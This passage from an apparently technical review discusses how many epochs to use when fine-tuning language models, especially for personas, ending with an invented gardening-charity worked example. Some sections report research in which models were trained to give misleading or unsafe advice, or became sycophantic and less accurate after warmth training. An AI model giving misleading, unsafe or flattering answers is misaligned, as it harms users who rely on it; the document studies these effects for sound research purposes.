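| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
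| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A character that slips after one out-of-character reply is a good example of shallow learning. But the second stage added both a new kind of text and several hundred more updates, so we can't tell from the table which one helped. An extra pass over the first-stage data would have been a useful comparison. Maiya and colleagues leave the amount and variety of the second-stage data to later work.

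More epochs won't fix a gap in what the examples cover. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models to play figures such as Beethoven and Cleopatra. A Beethoven model trained only on scenes from his life tried to answer when asked to write a sorting program in Python. Adding fewer than 100 "protective" scenes, in which someone presses the character about things he couldn't know, was enough to make the model say it didn't understand the question. It also expressed confusion at similar questions that weren't in the training set.

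### Signs of too many passes

None of these studies followed an intended character through 20 or 30 epochs, so the likely signs of overtraining come from related results.

Training for many epochs can make a model overuse stock phrases. If the tutor opens 40 of 1,000 training replies with the same joke, many passes could make that joke its most likely opening to almost any prompt. The measures of overlap across prompts described earlier would detect this. Too few prompts can cause a similar problem within a single epoch. Most of the second-stage data in *Open Character Training* came from only ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, with 1,000 responses to each. Maiya and colleagues found that the prose in conversations between copies of the model was far more varied, and adding these conversations reduced the loss of quality that can come from training a model on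 its own text.

A trait can also show up in answers where it doesn't belong, though which answers those are depends on what the character's author wanted. The humorous persona's description includes finding ways to add levity "even when discussing serious or complex topics", so a joke in an answer about a diagnosis would count as a success. The deliberately "misaligned" persona's description includes giving plausible but misleading advice. After training on that persona, Llama 3.1 8B's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 59.2 to 41.9 percent, while training on the gentle "loving" persona left it at 58.4. The test involves no conversation, so the lower score may mean that the model had learned its character well enough to apply it outside conversation.

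Training a model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate after only two epochs. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five chat models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. After two epochs, the models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions about 7 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when the user had stated a false belief. When two of the models were instead trained on colder versions of the same replies, they showed little or no such increase. The researchers compared only the original models with the two-epoch ones, so the results don't show whether one epoch would have done less harm or five would have done more.

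Reciting training answers is a bigger risk in character fine-tuning than in fine-tuning on ordinary chat data, because users tend to ask a character the questions its training examples cover, such as who it is, where it grew up or what it believes. Reciting a birthplace is harmless, but a character that tells the same childhood story word for word every time sounds like a recording. The recitation test described earlier would catch this.

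### The settings researchers used

*Character-LLM* is the clearest early case of deliberate overfitting. Shao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn each figure's Wikipedia page into 1,400 to 2,200 acted scenes, averaging about 13 turns. They trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B on each figure for 10 epochs, with the learning rate rising to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and then falling to zero. They used no dropout and let the model overfit because this had produced better text in preliminary experiments, even though perplexity on held-out scenes kept rising. Following LIMA's example, they chose by hand between the checkpoints from 5 and 10 epochs, using 10 held-out questions, which are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

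The finished models beat two chat models of the same size on personality, memory of the character's life and staying in role, as judged by GPT-3.5. They did less well at expressing the character's values, and Shao and colleagues suspect this was partly because the models' answers were short. The models could also be more convincing in voice than in factual detail. Their Beethoven describes his mother working as a seamstress during his early years in Vienna, but she died in Bonn before he moved there. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of only 0.2, so the interviews are weak evidence of how varied the models' answers could be.

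Maiya and colleagues used a single epoch for their second stage, with 12,000 transcripts per persona, LoRA at rank 64 and a batch size of 32. The paper prints the learning rate as $5^{-5}$, presumably meaning $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The total amount of training was fairly similar to that in *Character-LLM*, which used ten epochs. At a batch size of 64, ten epochs on *Character-LLM*'s average set of 1,600 scenes is 250 updates and roughly 10 million tokens, if a word averages about 1.3 tokens. One epoch of transcripts is 375 updates and about 8 million tokens, on top of the DPO stage. The biggest difference is that *Character-LLM* trained on each scene ten times, while Maiya and colleagues used each transcript only once.

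The smallest dataset comes from *TINY_SCHILLER* (Schutera, 2026), a collection of Friedrich Schiller's plays prepared for training small models. As a demonstration, Schutera trained a half-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 7,454 passages of dialogue from the plays, then for two more on 127 examples of lines by Karl Moor, the hero of *Die Räuber*. The second stage used a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and took three minutes.

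The model trained on Moor's lines more often than "two epochs" suggests. The first stage already included them, so the model trained on most of them as the target response four times. Each example also includes the three preceding speeches as context, so the same speech can appear in four examples per pass. After the second stage, the model predicted 98.9 percent of tokens correctly on three held-out examples, with a loss of 0.044. A small model can't normally predict eighteenth-century German drama that well, so it had most likely already seen those speeches. The figures therefore can't show whether two epochs taught the model the character, and Schutera makes no claim about the quality of the output.

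| Study | Training set | What the examples contain | Epochs (learning rate) | How the epoch count was set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 1,400 to 2,200 scenes per character | Scenes acted out from a biography | 10 ($2 \times 10^{-5}$) | Checkpoints at 5 and 10 compared by hand |
| Maiya and colleagues, second stage | 12,000 transcripts per persona | Self-descriptions and conversations in character | 1 ($5 \times 10^{-5}$) | Stated only |
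| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,617 conversations | Replies rewritten to be warmer | 2 | Read off a curve of warmth by epoch |
| Schutera, second stage | 127 examples | Lines from a play | 2 ($10^{-4}$) | Stated only |

### How fast warmth appears

Of these experiments, the warmth one comes closest to showing how a trait someone might want changes over epochs. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small, old language model, to compare how likely each reply was after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". In all five models, warmth rose most over the first two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers used the checkpoints from epoch 2.

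They relate this choice to earlier findings that too much fine-tuning causes overfitting. But a levelled-off curve isn't evidence of harm, since the score may have stopped rising simply because the models had become as warm as the replies they were trained to imitate. The results also come from checkpoints rather than separate runs.

The score measures how friendly the wording sounds, which is probably one of the easiest parts of a character to learn. A chat model is already fairly friendly, and making it warmer takes a small change on nearly every prompt. A character that has unusual opinions, or that must refuse requests the original model would fulfil, could need more epochs. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the warmth survived instructions to drop it, so even for this trait, two epochs may have been enough to change the wording but not to produce the kind of robustness Maiya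 and colleagues looked for.

### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how a trait learned on one topic spreads to others. They trained five chat models on examples of unsafe or sycophantic advice about a single topic, such as medicine. They used a judge model to measure how often the trait appeared in replies to new questions on that topic and on other topics, such as home repairs.

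The two rates followed a simple pattern:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{unfamiliar}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{familiar}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of replies that show the trait, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent about 1 and 98 percent about 2. For each pair of topics, the results from different models and settings fell close to the same line.

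Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, close to the value for going from medical advice to home repairs, and $\alpha$ is −0.5, chosen for illustration. A model that shows the trait in 90 percent of replies on the familiar topic would show it in 61 percent on the unfamiliar topic. If more training raised the first figure to 98 percent, the second would rise to 77 percent. The score on familiar topics can therefore be close to its maximum while the score on unfamiliar topics still has a lot of room to rise.

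Mukherjee and colleagues compared 1, 2 and 3 epochs on only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their standard run was one epoch on 2,048 examples at a batch size of 16, or 128 updates. They conclude that training length, like learning rate and weight decay, mostly moves a model along the line without changing the line's slope. The paper has separate plots for weight decay, LoRA rank and dataset size but none for epochs, so readers can't see how far a second or third epoch moved the model.

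If the conclusion is right, training for up to three passes over the data doesn't tie a trait more closely to its training topic. A model that reaches 80 percent on the familiar topic by repeating examples should do about as well on other topics as one that reached 80 percent without repetition, which is mildly encouraging for people with small datasets. However, a model that showed the trait only on the exact training prompts would score low on both familiar and unfamiliar topics, because even the questions on the familiar topic were new to it.

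The study provides little evidence about overtraining. Three epochs is a short run, and the researchers excluded any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the replies were incoherent or badly repetitive, so the plots could omit models damaged by too many epochs. Their judge also checks only whether a trait is present, so it wouldn't detect that a model expresses the trait with the same sentence every time. The measured rate depends heavily on how the judge is instructed. Unsafe replies on the training topic reached 98 percent with the researchers' own prompts, but never passed about 25 percent with stricter criteria from earlier work.

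Some traits also spread further beyond the training topic than others. Sycophancy appeared about as often on unfamiliar topics as on the training topic, while unsafe advice spread less. A new character would need its own measurements, and neither of these traits has a distinctive voice to learn. If a character appears reliably on its training topics but rarely elsewhere, adding examples on more topics seems better than training for more epochs. Training only the last three layers made unsafe advice spread less, which is useful for containing a bad trait but probably wrong for a character that should appear everywhere.

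### What should carry over from other data

None of these studies trained an intended character in separate runs of different lengths, such as 1, 3 and 10 epochs, and compared how well the model maintained it. Anyone choosing an epoch count therefore has to rely on research on instruction and reasoning fine-tuning, some of which transfers better than the rest.

Validation loss should also be a weak guide in character fine-tuning, perhaps even weaker, since a character leaves more freedom in wording than most of the customers' tasks that O'Neill and colleagues used. The preliminary experiments by Shao and colleagues support this, if they are reliable. A rising loss is still worth investigating, since it can also mean that the model is settling on a few stock wordings.

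The case for 16 or 32 epochs on long reasoning shouldn't apply to character fine-tuning, because a chat model can already finish a reply. The training instead has to replace the model's old voice. LIMA started from a model with no assistant persona, so its epoch counts may not fit this case either.

The loss of instruction following after long training on one narrow task could well carry over to character fine-tuning. A character dataset of only friendly chat might teach a model to chat when the user asks for a bare list of dates. Including examples in which the character does plain, formatted work and shows little personality should help, since the model can learn from them when to be less chatty.

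Values may be harder to add late in training than a voice. Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same first-person reflections on values, either throughout pretraining or only near the end. Only training on them throughout changed which values the models favored in moral dilemmas. Fine-tuning on a small dataset happens even later, and the experiments didn't test whether more epochs could make up for the late start. Still, the results are a reason to check a character's choices as well as its tone before deciding that it has had enough training.

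The benefit of giving the same prompts new responses seems most likely to transfer to character training. A character could answer a prompt in many ways, and repeating one reply shows the model only one of them. Maiya and colleagues trained for one epoch on data that included each of ten prompts 1,000 times, almost always with a different response. Training on repeated, identical replies might also make a character easier for later fine-tuning to erase, as repetition did for the reasoning of Sheikh's models, but no one has tested this by fine-tuning a finished character model on something else and checking whether the character remains.

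## How practitioners choose the number of epochs

Practitioners often copy the number of epochs from a paper. For long reasoning data, two well-known templates are *s1* (2025) and *LIMO* (2025), which both describe fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 worked solutions. *m1* (2025) reused the *s1* settings for medical questions. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to act step by step in text games and simulated households, took its number of epochs from an earlier paper, *AgentGen*.

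Other papers chose the number of epochs to suit the dataset. *Get more for less* (2024) used different numbers for small and large classification datasets. *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* (2025) compared several epoch counts on a very small dataset for extracting facts about historical figures from Hunan, China. The table also includes *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), a study of which weights to train. The epoch counts for LIMO, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 come from Kopiczko and colleagues. The training section of the LIMO paper's 817-example version doesn't give an epoch count.

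| Recipe | Examples | Epochs | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervised Fine Tuning of Large Language Models for Domain Specific Knowledge Graph* | 50, 100 and 150 | 10 to 50 | Five lengths compared |
| *LIMO* | 817 | 15 | Stated only |
| *s1* | 1,000 | 5 | Stated only |
| *m1* | 1,000 and 23,000 | 5 | Copied from s1 |
| *Get more for less*, small sets | Under 5,000 | 10 | Best scores |
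| *Get more for less*, larger sets | Up to 180,000 | Up to 3 | Best scores |
| *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* | 10,000 and 170,000 | 3 | Stated only |
| Fu and colleagues | 32,000 | 10, best checkpoint reported | Copied from AgentGen |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A large curated set | 2 to 3 | Stated only |
| Olmo 3 | Over 2 million | 2 | Stated only |

### What the recipes have in common

Practitioners tend to train for fewer epochs on larger datasets, partly because each epoch involves more training. Twenty epochs on 100 examples show the model 2,000 examples, counting repeats, the same as two epochs on 1,000. In the Hunan study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1 before training, between 80.6 and 82.0 after 10 epochs, and between 85.4 and 85.9 after 20. With so few examples, the model was still learning the task after 10 epochs.

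The pattern is loose, because some teams use the same number of epochs for datasets of very different sizes. *m1* used five epochs on both its smaller and larger datasets, which at a batch size of 16 is about 310 and 7,200 updates respectively. *m1* also reports a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, although it says it aimed to match the settings of *s1*, which reports $10^{-5}$. Either one of the papers has a misprint or the m1 models trained at ten times the s1 rate, in which case their five epochs amounted to much more training than five epochs at the s1 rate.

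Even when practitioners test several numbers of epochs, their choice may reflect the compute required as much as the quality of the results. *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on EUR-LEX, a set of European legal documents. The F1 score was 0.624 after one epoch, 0.647 after three and 0.655 after five. The researchers chose three because the result was good enough and training took less compute. That was sensible, but someone who copies the number without seeing the comparison might think three epochs gave the best score.

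Practitioners would often have enough compute to test several epoch counts. The *s1* run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At that speed, separate runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs would together take less than three hours and use about a ninth of the compute that the team used for a comparison run on all 59,000 candidate examples.

The main training setting the s1 paper did test was the maximum length of an example. When the limit was raised from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, the share of examples cut off fell from 74 percent to zero, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 50 percent. More epochs can't teach a model to finish its answers if the training examples are missing their endings, so it's worth checking for cut-off examples before training for longer.

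### How learning rate and batch size change the answer

A number of epochs copied from another recipe means little without the learning rate and batch size used with it. A larger batch gives fewer updates per epoch, and a higher learning rate doesn't easily make up for them. In one-epoch LoRA runs by O'Neill and colleagues, the best learning rate rose by only about 17 percent per doubling of the batch size for the smaller Qwen models, and not at all for Llama. Someone who increases a recipe's batch size from 8 to 32 therefore gets a quarter of the updates per epoch at nearly the same learning rate, and will probably need more epochs.

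Keeping the batch small is usually simpler. O'Neill and colleagues found that an epoch took almost the same time at every batch size they tried, and that smaller batches gave lower validation loss. But Ren and colleagues' experiments on long reasoning showed that extra updates don't fully replace extra passes over the data.

If the learning rate is too low, the model can seem to need more epochs. The comparison of constant and cosine schedules by O'Neill and colleagues suggests why. A cosine schedule's learning rate averages about half its peak, so the constant runs could move the weights roughly twice as far. At a tenth of the standard LoRA rate, this extra movement helped, and the constant runs had lower loss in all six comparisons. At three times the standard rate, it did harm, and the constant runs finished with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their own best checkpoints. More epochs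 also allow more movement, so they should help most when the rate is low and do the most harm when it is high.

Like Kopiczko and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their study of epochs on one-epoch runs and kept it for longer ones, where it may have been too high. With a lower rate, validation loss might have started rising later than the second epoch, but they didn't test this.

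### Rules for picking a run

The easiest way to choose among several runs or checkpoints is to take the one with the lowest validation loss, which requires only some reference responses that the model hasn't trained on. This works well for choosing a learning rate when the number of epochs is fixed, but it tends to favor stopping too early when the number of epochs varies. It can also pick the wrong base model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of O'Neill and colleagues' tasks, but the judges gave the Llama models' answers lower scores.

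Training until token accuracy on the training data nears 100 percent requires no held-out data. Kopiczko and colleagues found that token accuracy depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly on the size of the dataset. Olmo3-7B had memorized nearly everything after 16 epochs, whether it trained on 200 examples or 3,200. For a given model and learning rate, the rule therefore gives nearly the same number of epochs for every dataset. Token accuracy also doesn't measure what the model has lost, and nearly 100 percent is a poor target for anyone who doesn't want the model to recite its training data.

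A judge or reward model measures something closer to what users want. You need new prompts but no reference responses, so you can keep all your examples for training. The main drawbacks are bias, such as scoring long answers higher, and noise. If a model passes 70 percent of 50 prompts, the score has a standard error of 6.5 points. With 200 prompts, it is still 3.2. A difference of two or three points between 4 and 8 epochs is therefore weak evidence for either.

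Small benchmarks are even noisier. When *s1* compared training on 59,000 examples with training on 1,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference on AIME 2024 ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the larger set. It also found that changing the evaluation software's batch size could noticeably alter scores, even when the model always picked its most probable token. Runs being compared should at least be evaluated with the same software and settings.

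Reading the outputs can reveal problems that no one thought to measure, such as a joke that appears in every third reply. It works best if you shuffle the outputs and hide which run produced each one, because it's easy to favor the run you expected to win. You also need more prompts than most people are willing to read. If you compare two runs on 10 prompts, one has to win at least 9 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and on 50 prompts it has to win at least 33.

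Many people keep the last checkpoint, which takes no extra work. It is the right one for comparing separate runs of different lengths. But if someone copies the number of epochs from elsewhere and trains only once, keeping the last checkpoint doesn't test whether that number is a good choice.

### Choosing on the test set

Any of these comparisons can give a misleadingly good result if practitioners use the same test to choose the winner and to produce the published score. Fu and colleagues trained for 10 epochs, or about 5,000 updates, and reported the checkpoint with the best average results. They mention no separate validation tasks when describing the training, so they presumably averaged over the same five tasks as in the paper's main results.

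If all ten checkpoints were equally good, luck would still put the best score above the true average, and the researchers would report that score. When Fu and colleagues ran each task ten times with random sampling, the success rates had standard deviations between 1.3 and 4.6 points. If the errors on the five tasks are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest of ten such averages will be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 2 points, too high. This is only a rough estimate, because the main results don't use random sampling and checkpoints from one run have a lot in common.

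A bias of that size is too small to explain the paper's largest gains. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the 8-billion-parameter AgentRefine model succeeded 14.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for a model trained on an earlier dataset. But its score for partial progress on the same task was only 1.5 points higher than that of Llama's own chat version (42.6 against 41.1), a gap that the choice of checkpoint could easily explain. The paper also doesn't report which checkpoint was selected, so it isn't evidence for 10 epochs over 3.

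The remedy is to choose the number of epochs using one set of prompts and report scores on another. For example, *s1* used 90 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 during development, kept them out of the training data, and tested the finished model on the 2024 problems.

### A worked example

Suppose a gardening charity has 1,000 readers' questions with replies by its experts, and wants to fine-tune a chat model with LoRA to answer in the same way. At a batch size of 8, one epoch is 125 updates. The charity collects 300 new questions and checks that none of them rewords a training question. It uses 200 of them to choose between runs and keeps the other 100 for a final test. All the scores below are invented.

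It measures four things:

- quality, as the share of the 200 replies that a judge model finds acceptable, with an expert checking a sample of the verdicts
- instruction following, as the score on IFEval
- diversity, as the average distance in meaning between eight replies to the same question
- copying, as the longest run of words that any reply shares with a training reply

Before training, the charity decides what it will accept. Quality must be within 3 points of the best run, the IFEval score no more than 6 points below the original model's, and diversity at least 70 percent of the original's. No reply may share more than 20 consecutive words with a training reply. A company that trains on private messages might allow far less copying, and one whose model will do only one job might not care about IFEval.

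The charity then tries three learning rates at two training lengths and compares the quality of the results. It doesn't use validation loss, because the 8-epoch run with the lowest loss might be the one that changed the model least.

| Learning rate | Quality after 2 epochs | Quality after 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 60 | 75 |
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 66 | 78 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 69 | 70 |

If the charity had tuned the learning rate only on short runs, it would have used $10^{-3}$ for every run. Eight epochs would then have seemed barely better than two, scoring 70 compared with 69. With the best rate for each length, eight epochs scores 9 points higher than two.

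It uses $10^{-3}$ for the 1-epoch run and $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the 16-epoch run, and tries both rates at 4 epochs, where the lower rate scores 76 and the higher one 73. Every run starts from the original model and has its own warmup and decay. Including the learning-rate tests, training totals 55 epochs, less than twice what the five main runs alone would need.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Quality (%) | IFEval (%) | Diversity | Longest copied run (words) |
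|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 41 | 78 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 1 | $10^{-3}$ | 58 | 76 | 0.36 | 8 |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ | 69 | 74 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 4 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 76 | 73 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 8 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78 | 66 | 0.24 | 31 |
| 16 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 77 | 58 | 0.17 | 74 |

Only the 4-epoch run meets all four limits. The shorter runs do not meet the quality limit, and models trained for longer copy too much and lose too much diversity and instruction-following ability.

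The charity should still check whether the differences in quality are real. All the runs answered the same 200 questions, so it can count the questions on which two runs got different verdicts. Suppose 4 epochs did better than 2 on 26 questions and worse on 12. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3 or 4 percent of the time. If 8 epochs did better than 4 on 15 questions and worse on 11, that could easily be luck, so the charity would have little reason to prefer 8 epochs even if it cared only about quality.

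The decision would be harder if the 8-epoch run had scored 86. The charity could then read the 31-word copied passage to see whether it is harmless, like standard advice about watering, or harmful, like details of a reader's illness. It could also average the run's weights with those of an early checkpoint, as Dang and colleagues did to preserve variety, and measure the averaged model in the same way.

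Finally, the charity repeats the 2-epoch and 4-epoch runs with a different random seed. If 4 epochs scores higher again, the charity tests the 4-epoch model once on the 100 questions it set aside. This score is the fairer one to publish, and it will probably be a little below 76 because luck played a part in which model scored highest.

### When there is time for only one or two runs

If a full comparison isn't practical, you can use the faults in the first run's output to decide what to change. If the model's replies don't resemble the examples, for instance because they have headings and bullet points when the training replies had none, it probably needs more epochs or a higher learning rate. If it has the right style but gives nearly the same reply every time, or repeats training sentences, fewer epochs may help.

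Training for fewer epochs may not preserve much variety, though, since Sha and colleagues' models lost most of theirs within the first few. Adding a second or third reply to each prompt may work better.

Some models repeat their training replies when a question resembles one in the training data and revert to their original style when it doesn't. Changing the number of epochs would probably make one of these faults worse, so it's better to add examples on more topics.
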